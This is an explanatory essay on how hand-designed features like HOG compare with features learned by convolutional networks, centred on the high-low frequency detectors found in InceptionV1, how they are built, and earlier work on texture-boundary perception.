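# Learned features in vision models that no hand designer anticipated

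## What is a hand-designed feature, and why did learned ones seem opaque?

Computer vision is the branch of computing concerned with getting information out of images, such as whether a photograph contains a pedestrian or what breed of dog it shows. A single pixel reveals almost nothing about either question, so vision systems measure features, which are properties of the image that bear on the answer, such as where the edges are and which way they run. For about half a century, engineers wrote the formulas for features themselves. Since 2012, most vision systems have instead relied on neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values. A training procedure changes those values bit by bit until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples, and features form in the process without anyone specifying them. Engineers already knew some of these features, but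 others surprised the people who found them, and some have no ready name.

### Features written by hand

Yann LeCun, in *Scene Understanding With Deep Learning*, a lecture of June 2013, dated the traditional design of a recognition system to the late 1950s. It has two parts. A fixed feature extractor turns the image into a list of measurements, and a classifier, which is the only part that learns, weighs the measurements and gives a verdict. LeCun's example was the Perceptron, a learning machine built at Cornell in 1960, which computes

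y = sign( W₁F₁(X) + W₂F₂(X) + … + b )

Here X is the image, each F is a feature, each W is a feature's weight in the decision, and b is a constant. A person writes the F's, and training then sets the W's and b.

The histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, is a good example of a hand-designed feature. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs presented it in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005) as a way to find people in photographs. University of Maryland course slides, *Histogram of Oriented Gradients (HOG)*, explain how to compute it for the standard window, 64 pixels wide and 128 high.

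At each pixel, the program subtracts the left neighbour's brightness from the right neighbour's to get a horizontal difference, gx, and does the same vertically to get gy. The two differences make an arrow with length √(gx² + gy²) and angle arctan(gy/gx). If gx is 40 and gy is 30, the length is 50 and the angle is about 37 degrees. Brightness is changing quite sharply there in that direction, which usually means an edge runs at right angles to it.

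Next the program cuts the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels, 8 cells across and 16 down. Within each cell it sorts the 64 arrows into nine ranges of angle and adds up the lengths in each range. That is the histogram: nine totals for how much edge the cell contains at each slant. The program then groups the cells into overlapping blocks of two by two and rescales the totals within each block, so that a person in shade and a person in sunlight produce similar numbers. A block moves one cell at a time, which leaves room for 7 positions across and 15 down:

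7 × 15 blocks × 4 cells × 9 orientations = 3,780 numbers

(The window has only 128 cells and so 1,152 separate totals. The count rises to 3,780 because most cells belong to four blocks, and each block rescales them differently.)

An engineer can say what any of the 3,780 features measures before the program has processed any photographs. Each one measures the amount of edge at a particular angle in one small square, relative to the squares around it.

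Dalal and Triggs designed HOG by experiment, not from a theory of what people look like. They varied each stage of the computation, kept what worked, and concluded that fine-scale gradients, a fine division of angles, fairly coarse cells and careful contrast correction all mattered. HOG clearly beat earlier feature sets. It separated people from background almost perfectly on the existing test, the MIT pedestrian database, so Dalal and Triggs assembled a harder dataset with more than 1,800 annotated images.

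The later systems also had learned parts. According to LeCun, the usual object recogniser between 2006 and 2012 had a middle stage between its hand-designed features and its classifier. The features were HOG or SIFT (an older descriptor, also built from edge orientations), and they stayed fixed. An algorithm learned the middle stage from unlabelled images, for example by sorting small patches into clusters.

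### Features learned from pixels

A convolutional network, the kind of neural network that took over computer vision, learns the bottom as well. It is a stack of layers, each of which works on the numbers coming from the layer below, with the pixels at the start. A layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the sum if it is above zero and zero otherwise:

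a = max( 0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b )

Each neuron in the first layer takes a small patch of pixels as input. The network applies the same weights at every position in the image, because designers expect a detector that is useful in one corner to be useful in another. Researchers commonly treat the copies at all positions as one neuron, or filter, which outputs one number for each region of the image. Between some layers, the network also pools neighbouring outputs, replacing them with a summary such as their maximum.

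HOG fits this description fairly well. Its left-right subtraction is a filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1, and its histograms are a kind of pooling. LeCun likewise considered the whole mainstream pipeline not very different from a convolutional network. The two differ in who sets the weights. Geoffrey Hinton explained in *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning* that changing a neuron's incoming weights changes the feature it responds to, so learning the weights means learning the features.

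Training begins with random weights. The program runs a batch of labelled images through the network and compares the outputs with the correct labels. It then uses a method called backpropagation to calculate, for all the weights at once, how a small change in each would affect the error. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error and takes the next batch. Nobody specifies what a neuron in the middle of the network should measure, but people still decide how many layers there are, how many neurons each has and how they connect. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the field based partly on interviews, describes how designers' effort moved from features to these choices of architecture, which they settled largely by trial and error.

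A neuron's activation is the number it outputs, and the term also refers to the list of these numbers for a whole layer. If a layer has 256 neurons and we keep only each neuron's largest output across the image, the layer's activation is a list of 256 numbers, or a point in a 256-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of the neurons, such as 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

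Directions matter because a network's features may not correspond to single neurons. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014), Agrawal, Girshick and Malik looked for "grandmother cells", neurons that respond strongly to every member of one class and to nothing else. They measured how well each of the 256 filters in one layer could pick out the images of a given class by itself. A few did well, but identifying most classes required several filters together. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in their essay *Zoom In* that a network's features correspond to directions in the space of its activations. On that view, a neuron is a convenient place to look for a feature, but it may not represent exactly one.

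Most of the networks discussed here were trained on ImageNet, a collection begun by Li Fei-Fei and colleagues. Cardon and colleagues report that it contains 14 million images, which paid online workers sorted into 21,841 categories. The annual ImageNet competition used a thousand of these categories and a little over a million training images. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the competition with a convolutional network of 60 million weights. According to LeCun, the correct label was missing from the network's top five predictions for 15% of images, compared with 25% for the previous state of the art.

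Google researchers built InceptionV1 for the same task two years later, and it became the standard network to study for people who wanted to know what such networks contain. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, Olah and colleagues found detectors in its first five layers for boundaries, curves, circles, spirals and triangles, then for eyes, and crude ones for very small heads.

### The first layer and the second

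Learned features are not always surprising. In the 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, and found that those in V1, an early stage of visual processing, respond to edges and bars at particular angles. Designers had long used filters of this type, and learning algorithms produce much the same filters when they set the first-layer weights.

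In *Deep Learning*, a May 2008 talk, Yann LeCun showed filters learned from patches of natural photographs and labelled them "V1-like". He also compared them with hand-designed filters on Caltech-101, a test with about 30 training images for each kind of object. A system with 96 learned filters recognised 58% of the test images. A system by Nicolas Pinto and James DiCarlo scored 59% using Gabor filters, which are striped patches that fade out at the edges and are defined by a formula. The comparison is loose because the second system worked at several scales and the first apparently did not, but it gives no sign that learning had found anything at this level that designers lacked.

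"We can't build the second layer features by hand!" LeCun wrote on one slide. He did not explain why, but a likely reason is that engineers have less to guide them at that layer. To describe a patch of pixels, they can begin with edges, a choice supported by both physics and physiology. Edges themselves can be arranged in a vast number of ways, and there is very little to indicate which arrangements to choose. The number of weights also makes hand design difficult. The 2012 ImageNet winner had about 35,000 in its first layer and about 307,000 in its second.

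In 2008 this was still largely unproven. LeCun's own network with two learned layers scored 54% on Caltech-101, below both of the systems just mentioned. When he trained a convolutional network from labels alone, without first learning from unlabelled images, it scored 20%. He conceded on the same slides that the fixed-feature design was the only one that worked with so few examples per class. So engineers had good evidence for keeping to hand-designed features until large labelled collections arrived.

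### The complaint about opacity

Performance was only part of their case. A feature engineer around 2012 might have added, "Every number my detector uses has a stated meaning. When it mistakes a lamp-post for a pedestrian, I can look up which measurements led to that decision, and I know what they measure. Your network makes fewer mistakes, but neither of us can say what its middle layers measure, so we can't explain its mistakes or check that its correct answers rest on anything sensible."

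Agrawal, Girshick and Malik gave the clearest dated statement of this contrast in print in 2014. They observed that SIFT and HOG "afford an intuitive interpretation" as histograms of edge responses, but that "we have little understanding" of the features in a network's layers. They had already switched to neural networks by then. Ross Girshick had led the work that brought convolutional networks to object detection. Jitendra Malik, by his own account in Communications of the ACM, had been one of the sceptics who did not expect neural networks to compete with "our hand designed features and architectures". They treated the lack of understanding as something experiments could remedy, and went on to run some.

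An anonymous vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed in March 2018 recalled how people reacted when Krizhevsky presented the 2012 result. Established researchers, he said, believed that you had to understand your features and be able to explain why you had built the system that way, "and then this guy arrives, with a big black box". Hinton said that a reviewer for CVPR, the field's leading conference, rejected a paper by LeCun and co-workers because it "tells us nothing about computer vision because everything's learned". It was probably the paper on labelling scenes by Clément Farabet and colleagues, which LeCun's 2013 slides list as rejected from CVPR 2012. The reviewer's worry was different from the engineer's, since a system could be safe to use and still teach vision scientists nothing.

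These two stories were told by the winning side or from memory. LeCun attributed the hostility to the fact that feature engineering was the "bread-and-butter" of much of the field. That may well explain why people were hostile, but it does not answer their complaint.

Hand-designed features were less transparent than critics of learned features assumed. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), researchers turned HOG measurements back into pictures and paid online workers to decide from those pictures alone whether an object was present. The workers had trouble, but did better with the original photographs, and the researchers treated the difference as a measure of how much information HOG discards. They also concluded that the deformable parts model, a leading detector built on HOG, was already close to the best possible with those features.

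Someone can therefore know how all 3,780 numbers are defined and still be unable to tell from them what is in the window. The engineer's advantage was that he could say what each number measured. It was harder, even for him, to explain why a weighted sum of thousands of them came out above zero for a lamp-post.

### Three meanings of "unanticipated"

The complaint is stronger if a network's features are unfamiliar to the people who have to check it. Whether they are unfamiliar depends on what "a feature that nobody anticipated" means, and writers on the subject switch between at least three meanings.

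A feature is *unspecified* if the designers of that particular network did not ask for it. Nearly everything a network learns is unanticipated in this sense, including the first-layer edge filters that any engineer would recognise, so we learn very little about a feature from knowing that it is unspecified.

A feature is *unproposed* if nobody in computer vision or the study of animal and human sight had suggested it before it turned up in a network. This is a historical claim, so a single earlier paper can disprove it. Curve detectors do not qualify. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) uses them as an example of an unsurprising feature, since physiologists had already discovered them in the visual cortex of animals. The article's main subject, a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or coarse content on the other, is a stronger candidate.

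A feature may also be *unnamed*, meaning that no short phrase picks it out. This is a matter of degree, because a full list of weights describes any neuron exactly but is too long to use. A feature also stops being unnamed once someone coins a name for it, as happened when someone looked at a group of neurons and called them "high-low frequency detectors". The useful test is probably whether a person could convey the feature briefly in words that were already available.

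In practice, one of these meanings can apply to a feature when another doesn't. A feature can be new to science yet easy to describe once someone has noticed it. It can also be a mix of familiar things, such as a bit of fur and a bit of car door, that no existing phrase describes. The engineer's complaint is mostly about features without names, but most of the evidence people offer for it concerns features that were unspecified, or at best unproposed.

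### Ways of looking at a learned feature

To decide whether a feature has a name, someone must first find out what it responds to, and researchers mostly use three methods.

Feature visualization starts from an image of random noise and gradually adjusts the pixels until a chosen neuron or direction responds strongly. The result is a synthetic, often odd-looking picture of what activates that neuron or direction.

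Dataset examples are the real images from a large collection that make the neuron or direction respond most strongly.

Both methods concentrate on the strongest responses, and Agrawal and colleagues warned early on about what this leaves out. If the ten images that most excite a filter are all cats, we still can't tell from them whether the filter ignores most other cats, or whether it responds moderately to many things that are not cats.

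Tuning curves, which physiologists had long used on living cells, help with this. The experimenter varies one property of an artificial stimulus, such as the angle of a line, and plots the neuron's response at each value, including values where it hardly responds. Schubert and colleagues combined tuning curves with the other two methods to study high-low frequency detectors, as Dynamically Typed reported when the article came out.

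## What do high-low frequency detectors do, and how are they built?

Researchers found high-low frequency detectors while cataloguing the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1. The project began because Chris Olah wanted to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts these neurons into families by what they detect, using feature visualizations, dataset examples and the weights into and out of each neuron.

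A vision researcher could have predicted most of the neuron families nearest the pixels. Dynamically Typed reported that 85% of the neurons in the first layer detect lines or contrasting colours. Some neurons in the second layer respond to an edge at a given angle almost regardless of its exact position or which side is darker, as "complex cells" in the visual cortex do. About a quarter of the third layer consists of line detectors, and the layer also has tiny detectors for curves and corners. Olah and colleagues grouped neurons by what they detect, not by whether anyone had expected them, so estimating the overall share of expected types requires judgement. That share is clearly high in the early layers and lower in the later ones. The fifth layer, for instance, has detectors for fur that parts the way hair does on a head.

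The fifteen high-low frequency detectors in the catalogue's range are all in the fourth layer, mixed3a. Most of InceptionV1 consists of nine modules, each a group of parallel convolutional layers. As *Summit* (2019) explains, the number and letter in a name like mixed3a give the module's position, so mixed3a is the first of the nine and mixed3b is the second. The detectors make up only 1.4% of the 1,056 neurons in the catalogue's range, which is weak evidence that the early layers contain many unexpected features.

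The catalogue probably makes those layers look tidier than they are. Olah and colleagues called their families ad hoc, had little confidence in some of them, and spent only a few minutes on many neurons. In mixed3b they found many neurons with no simple description, including some that seem to be early steps toward detecting an animal's body part but also respond to plenty of other things. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later added curve detectors that the neuron-by-neuron search had missed. Automatic labelling also has problems. Network Dissection, which matches each neuron to the closest entry in a fixed list of concepts, linked one mixed3b neuron to cats, but to Olah and colleagues it looked like a detector for whiskers pointing left.

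### What the neurons respond to

Spatial frequency measures how rapidly brightness alternates across an image. Gravel and tweed have a lot of high-frequency content, while a clear sky or a blurred background has mostly low-frequency content. In *Zoom In*, Olah and his co-workers wrote that high-low frequency detectors had at first confused them. Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and colleagues then studied the whole family of these neurons in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, and began by testing whether the name was right.

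The first hint came from feature visualization, which produced a synthetic image for each of the fifteen neurons with a fine pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other. A single image might show only one of several things that excite a neuron, so the researchers also generated batches of images for the same neuron, optimizing them to differ from one another. The patterns varied, but the contrast between fine and smooth remained.

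The dataset examples were more varied. The photographs that most strongly activated neuron 136 of mixed3a included the latticework of a microphone, the head feathers of a hummingbird and the rubber dots on a ThinkPad's pointing stick, all sharp against a blurred background. It also responded to the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, where nothing is out of focus, and to the text of a watermark, which doesn't mark the edge of an object. So "boundary detector" would be the wrong name for these neurons, even though they often respond at boundaries.

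To measure the tuning curves, Schubert and colleagues made artificial images with a fine pattern in one half and a coarse pattern in the other. They rotated the images through all angles and also varied the ratio between the two frequencies, partly to check that a neuron's response to angle did not depend on one choice of pattern. Each neuron responded only within a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen neurons covered the full 360 degrees.

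A family of high-low frequency detectors has to cover all 360 degrees of orientation because the two sides of the pattern differ. Rotating the pattern by 180 degrees swaps its fine and smooth sides, and a different neuron then responds. A line looks the same after that rotation, so a family of line detectors has to cover only 180 degrees.

### A detector for a row of eight pixels

A toy example shows how such a neuron differs from an ordinary edge detector. Let 0 be black and 1 white, and take this row of pixels:

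0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5

The left half of the image is striped and the right half is plain grey. Both halves have a mean brightness of 0.5, so a filter that subtracts the left mean from the right mean gives 0 and detects no edge between them.

Now take the differences between neighbouring pixels within each half, and drop their signs. On the left they are 1, 1 and 1, with an average of 1. On the right they are all 0. Call these averages D(left) and D(right). A detector for "fine on the left, smooth on the right" computes

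response = max( 0, D(left) − D(right) ) = max( 0, 1 − 0 ) = 1

If we reverse the row so that the grey comes first, the response is max(0, 0 − 1) = 0. A mirror-image detector, which subtracts in the opposite order, gives 1 for the reversed row and 0 for the original.

| Row of pixels | Brightness edge (right mean − left mean) | Fine-left detector | Fine-right detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
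| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

High-low frequency detectors don't respond to the ordinary edge in the third row. They also don't respond to the last row, which is striped throughout, because they detect changes in texture rather than texture itself.

A single filter on the pixels, with no step that drops signs, could not do the same job, because its response would depend on exactly where the stripes fall. If the stripes in the first row shift by one pixel, so that the left half reads 1, 0, 1, 0, the average of the shifted row and the original is 0.5 everywhere, which is plain grey. A filter is a weighted sum, so its outputs for the two striped rows must average out to its output for plain grey. A detector of texture change should give 0 for plain grey, so if it gives +2 for one striped row, it must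 give −2 for the other, which the neuron's cut-off turns into 0.

Dropping the sign of a difference d is easy with two neurons and a third that adds them up:

|d| = max( 0, d ) + max( 0, −d )

InceptionV1 has something close to this arrangement. According to *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, the striped filters in its first layer almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, and second-layer neurons add the members of a pair together. This probably helps explain why high-low frequency detectors appear only after a few layers.

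The toy detector uses familiar ingredients. HOG also ignores whether a brightness difference runs up or down when it measures an arrow's length, and it adds up the lengths over a region. *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (Entezari and Bair, 2019) mentions an old measure of blur from computer vision that sums the differences between neighbouring pixels along every row and column. The toy detector compares that measure between two halves of an image.

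### How InceptionV1 builds them

Schubert and colleagues examined the weights to find out how the network builds its high-low frequency detectors, and considered two possible constructions. The earlier neurons might respond to fine or coarse texture at any angle, in which case a detector would get its orientation entirely from how it arranges them in its field of view. Or the earlier neurons might already be oriented, each detecting a small piece of a texture boundary, and the detector might line up several pieces that point the same way. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls the first kind of circuit "invariant→equivariant" and the second "equivariant→equivariant". An invariant neuron responds the same way however the image is rotated, while an equivariant family contains rotated copies of a neuron, so rotating the image shifts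 the response from one copy to the next.

The two constructions would produce different weights. If a detector for a vertical boundary combines neurons that already detect pieces of vertical boundary, the weights from those neurons should form a positive stripe down the middle. If it combines neurons that detect unoriented textures, the weights from each neuron should be positive on one side and negative on the other.

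The weights show the two-sided pattern. For neuron 110 of mixed3a, most of the strongly connected neurons in the layer below either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the opposite. The researchers found the same two groups of earlier neurons across all the detectors. One group seems to respond to fine textures in general, and the other to coarse ones.

By eye this is convincing but loose. To check it, Schubert and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization, or NMF, a technique for approximating a large table of numbers by a few simple patterns multiplied together. A detector has a separate weight for every earlier neuron at every position in its field of view. Write w(n, p) for the weight from earlier neuron n at position p. The factorization looks for an approximation of the form

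w(n, p) ≈ h(n) · s(p) + l(n) · t(p)

The nonnegative numbers h(n) and l(n) give each neuron's share in two groups. The maps s(p) and t(p) show where in the field of view each group excites or inhibits the detector, so their values can be positive or negative. All the detectors share the same h and l, but each has its own s and t. Suppose one earlier neuron has weights of 0.9, 0 and −0.9 from left to right, and another has 0.6, 0 and −0.6. Both sets of weights are multiples of the pattern 1, 0, −1, so the factorization can store just that pattern and the shares 0.9 and 0.6.

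The factorization produced a high-frequency factor and a low-frequency factor, both of which are directions rather than single neurons. The five largest shares range from 0.93 down to 0.55 in the high-frequency factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the low-frequency factor, so no single neuron represents "coarse texture". Schubert and colleagues repeated the factorization one layer further down and found a similar pair.

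A visualization of the high-frequency factor looks generically fine-grained, and one of the low-frequency factor looks smooth. The researchers also tested the labels by giving the network single-frequency images, varying the frequency and angle, and plotting how strongly each factor responded. The angle had little effect on either factor. The high-frequency factor responded to high frequencies and the low-frequency factor to low ones, which fits the first construction.

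The maps s(p) and t(p) turned out to be close to mirror images in sign. Where the high-frequency factor excites a detector, the low-frequency factor inhibits it, and the other way round. If we write H(p) and L(p) for how active the two factors are at position p, and take t(p) to be −s(p), the whole detector comes down to

a ≈ max( 0, Σ s(p) · [ H(p) − L(p) ] + b )

where the sum runs over positions. The quantity in square brackets measures how fine the texture is at a point, and s(p) compares it from one side to the other. This is an edge filter that works on fineness instead of brightness. Schubert and colleagues even noticed a 1-2-1 profile in the columns of weights, which reminded them of the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector that engineers wrote by hand. In the toy example, s is +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and the average neighbour difference does duty for H − L.

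Olah and colleagues point out that rotated detectors use rotated versions of s and are otherwise much the same. InceptionV1's convolutional design copies each detector to every position but not to other angles, so the model learned the rotated copies in training.

Neuron 181 of conv2d2, the third layer and the one below, does not quite fit. It responds to a contrast between textures, so it already has some spatial structure and seems suited to the second construction. However, its weights to detector 70 follow the high-frequency pattern, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall, rather than forming a stripe down the middle. Schubert and colleagues suggest that the neuron may simply respond more strongly to fine textures.

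### What the next layer does with them

Features are usually named for what excites them, but their role in the network also depends on how later neurons use their output. Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons in mixed3b by the strength of their connections to the fifteen detectors, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weights so that excitation and inhibition both counted. Of the top 20, eight help detect boundaries of some sort. Others respond to bumps and notches, hourglass shapes, or a texture surrounded by a different texture.

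Neuron 345 of mixed3b is a good example. It detects vertical boundaries between objects, and it draws on edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines as well as high-low frequency detectors. It responds about equally whether the fine texture is on the left or on the right. In terms of the toy, it adds the fine-left detector to the fine-right one:

max( 0, D(left) − D(right) ) + max( 0, D(right) − D(left) ) = |D(left) − D(right)|

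Many of the later neurons combine the detectors in this way. This makes sense for finding objects, since a bird in focus may have blurred trees on either side of it. Mixed3a encodes which side has the higher frequency, and these neurons discard that information one layer later.

Some neurons in mixed3b have strong negative weights from high-low frequency detectors at particular angles, so a change in texture at those angles reduces their response. Schubert and colleagues interpret this as a check that part of an object continues without a break.

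*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* goes further and calls boundary detection the apparent "goal" of the high-low frequency detectors, because training creates a feature only if later features benefit from it. Eight out of 20 is decent evidence that boundary detection is their largest single use, though it leaves a good deal of other use. The ranking is also based only on weights, and a large weight matters little if the neuron behind it is seldom active. A more direct test would be to remove the detectors and measure how much worse neuron 345 gets at finding boundaries.

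### The same detectors in other networks

High-low frequency detectors also appear in networks other than InceptionV1, which dates from 2014. *Zoom In* reported similar neurons in several other networks but described the evidence as anecdotal. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* examined three networks more carefully: AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition; InceptionV4, a later relative of InceptionV1; and ResNetV2-50, a deeper network with a rather different design. Each has its own family of these neurons, which together cover the full circle of orientations.

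| Network | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | about 29% |
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | about 33% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | about 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | about 29% |

Depth here is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. The agreement is striking, although AlexNet has so few layers that a detector could appear at only a few depths.

Schubert and colleagues repeated the factorization in AlexNet and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and again found a fine-texture factor and a coarse-texture factor with opposite maps. In InceptionV1, the connections from conv2d2 to mixed3a pass through an intermediate step with few channels, which pushes the weights towards a simple factored form whatever the features are. The researchers suggested that this might be part of why the two factors came out so cleanly. It can't be the whole reason, because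 similar factors appear in networks without that step.

The training data could still matter. Most of these networks learned from ImageNet, and Entezari and Bair observe that image collections like it contain many sharp birds and insects on blurred backgrounds. Detecting changes of focus would obviously help a network trained on such pictures. But Schubert and colleagues found a few candidate detectors in a copy of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scenes, and some neurons in the visual cortex of mice respond to similar two-part patterns. Schubert and colleagues grant that one could invent a dataset on which the detectors would not form, but they expect them to form on most practical ones.

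### Can the pictures mislead?

Schubert and colleagues argued that feature visualization establishes a causal link between the image and the neuron's response, since every pixel that differs from the initial noise is there because it made the neuron respond more. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) disputes that such images explain how a network handles natural images.

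Researchers first connected a feather-detecting unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 to five other units, so that the resulting unit responded to feathers in photographs but had a doughnut as its visualization. A small classifier, which distinguished photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy, determined whether the feather unit's or the doughnut unit's signal passed through. By doing the same across the whole last layer, the researchers could shuffle all the visualizations arbitrarily, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same visualization with no loss of accuracy.

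The experiment shows that a unit's visualization can fail to match its behaviour on photographs. Nobody has suggested that anyone tampered with InceptionV1 in this way, but Geirhos and colleagues looked for signs of the same mismatch in the untouched network. They made visualizations for the last-layer units, each of which stands for one ImageNet class, fed these images back in, and compared the activations in every layer with those for real photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of one class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored around 0, so a synthetic cat activated those layers no more like a real cat than a photograph of a pizza would.

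We can't conclude much about high-low frequency detectors from this result, even though their layer, mixed3a, lies well within the first two thirds. The test images were optimized for units at the top of the network, many layers from the input. High-low frequency detectors have only three layers below them, and their visualizations show simple patterns that do occur in photographs. A fair test would compare how their visualizations and dataset examples affect conv2d2.

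The theoretical part of the paper is harder to get around. Suppose someone gives us the image that excites a neuron most, the image that excites it least, and the neuron's output for both. We would like to predict its output for any other image. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for any prediction rule, and any neuron, there is another possible neuron with exactly the same two images and outputs for which the rule fails badly:

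worst error ≥ (highest output − lowest output) / 2

We could do that well by always guessing the midpoint. Two neurons might both respond most to "fine left, smooth right" and least to the reverse, while one also responds strongly to dogs' faces, and we could not tell from those two images which one did. The theorem concerns guarantees, not how often training produces such neurons, but it does mean that the best image alone cannot establish what a neuron detects. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore, not to confirm, and always together with other methods.

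Most of the case for high-low frequency detectors meets that standard. The tuning curves cover weak responses as well as the strongest. The weights add a different kind of evidence because, together with the layers below, they determine a neuron's output for every possible image. The theorem applies to someone who has only the extreme images, and Geirhos and colleagues say that strong additional knowledge about a network can make visualization reliable. Anyone reading the weights would also have noticed the sabotage, since the doughnut trick needs an extra classifier that takes its input directly from the image.

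The visualizations show only greens and magentas on the high-frequency side. The factorization of the weights suggests that this is because bright greens and magentas slightly activate the high-frequency factor, rather than because the neurons are partly colour detectors.

However, the researchers analyzed a simplified version of the weights. The two factors capture the main pattern but not all of it. For the narrow step before mixed3a, the researchers multiplied two sets of weights together and ignored the cut-off at zero between them. For the connections from further down, they ignored all the cut-offs, and conceded that this was not a great approximation of what the network does. We also can't determine from the weights what the earlier neurons measure, so the labels "high frequency" and "low frequency" depend on the factors' tuning curves, which come from artificial wave patterns that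 look little like photographs.

Entezari and Bair supply some of the missing evidence from natural images. They were studying blur in AlexNet, apparently without knowing of the work on InceptionV1, and did not use optimized images. For each of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's second layer, they searched about 36 million patches of photographs for the ten that excited it most and the ten that suppressed it most. By their subjective count, 36 neurons (14%) responded mainly to a boundary between sharp and blurred regions, and another 16 did so secondarily. They measured each neuron's output before the cut-off at zero, so they could also see what suppressed it. In their clearest example, the ten most suppressive patches had the texture and the blur on swapped sides, as the toy detector predicts.

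In that example, the best patches also tended to run from light to dark, so brightness may account for part of the response. Stimuli with equal brightness on both sides, like the row of eight pixels, would separate the effect of brightness from that of frequency. The example also includes only the ten best and ten worst patches, so moderate responses remain untested.

*Zoom In* describes a more demanding test that Olah's group ran on curve detectors. They set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their own account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the learned circuit. The essay suggests that the same approach would work for high-low frequency detectors, but Schubert and colleagues did not report trying it. If a hand-set version matched the learned neurons on ordinary photographs, including their moderate responses, the objection from *Don't trust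 your eyes* would hardly apply to this feature.

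## Had anyone anticipated the high-low frequency detector?

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues wrote that they would not have expected to find such neurons. By the end of the article, they wondered whether the neurons were so strange after all. Photographers call the look of an out-of-focus background bokeh, and blur can act as a depth cue in virtual reality, so perhaps many vision systems measure it. The article cites work on neural networks and the physiology of the visual cortex, but nothing on how people see the boundary between two textures or how a machine can judge distance from blur. Researchers had studied both since at least the 1980s.

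### The edge of a zebra

Landy and Graham (2002), in *Visual Perception of Texture*, explain the texture problem with a photograph of a herd of zebras. Where one zebra stands in front of another, people see a continuous edge, even though neither the colour nor the average brightness changes at the border. Along that border, black meets white in some places, white meets black in others, and black meets black in others.

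According to Landy and Graham, the vision researcher H. C. Nothdurft suggested in 1985 that finding an edge between two patterns is like finding an edge in brightness. A visual system could measure some aspect of the pattern at each point, such as its local orientation or scale, and look for places where that measurement changes quickly. He called the rate of change the "structure gradient". For scale, this gradient is close to what high-low frequency detectors measure.

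The standard way to detect a border between textures is the filter-rectify-filter model. First, a small filter, such as a striped patch, runs over the whole image. Inside a matching texture, its output swings between strongly positive and strongly negative, so the average is about zero and can't be used to distinguish the texture. The model therefore rectifies the output by dropping the signs or keeping only the positive part. A larger filter then compares the rectified output in neighbouring regions, and its response peaks at the border. By 1991 the model was so common that Chubb and Landy named it the "back pocket model", because researchers kept pulling it out of a back pocket to explain new findings.

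The toy detector for a row of eight pixels is a model of this kind. Anyone who knew the back pocket model could have built it by choosing a fine-scale first filter and a second filter that subtracts right from left.

### What Malik and Perona discarded

Malik and Perona (1990), in *Preattentive texture discrimination with early vision mechanisms*, worked out a version in full detail. Their model predicts how easily people can tell two textures apart at a glance. It has 96 filters, with six oriented and two round ones at each of twelve spatial frequencies. The positive and negative parts of each filter's output form separate channels, which makes 192 channels. Malik and Perona kept the signs because a model that drops them responds identically to a texture of bright bars and a texture of dark bars, which people can easily tell apart.

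Strong responses then suppress weaker ones nearby. The last stage smooths each channel and measures how steeply it changes from place to place:

texture gradient = maxᵢ | ∇( Rᵢ ∗ G ) |

Here Rᵢ is the activity of channel i after the suppression, and ∗ G means smoothing it over a neighbourhood. The symbol ∇ gives an arrow in the direction of steepest increase, and the vertical bars take the arrow's length. The model uses the channel with the longest arrow. Malik and Perona compared the model's output with published measurements of human performance, and it ranked the texture pairs in the same order as people.

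The last stage never subtracts a coarse channel from a fine one. It also discards which side has the finer texture. At a border with fine texture on the left, the arrow for a fine channel points left, but the model keeps only the arrow's length. Malik and Perona suggested that a brain could compute the arrows with cells like the edge-sensitive cells of V1, but with larger fields of view and probably in a later area. Such a cell would have a preferred side, because it adds up activity on one side and subtracts activity on the other. To get a high-low frequency detector, they would only have had to compare a fine channel with a coarse one, but they needed these cells only to compute a measure that ignores sides.

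A small calculation shows both differences. It leaves out the suppression and uses H and L for the activity of a fine and a coarse channel.

| Left half | Right half | Fine channel only, left − right | Malik and Perona's last stage | High-low frequency detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine (H = 1, L = 0) | Coarse (H = 0, L = 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
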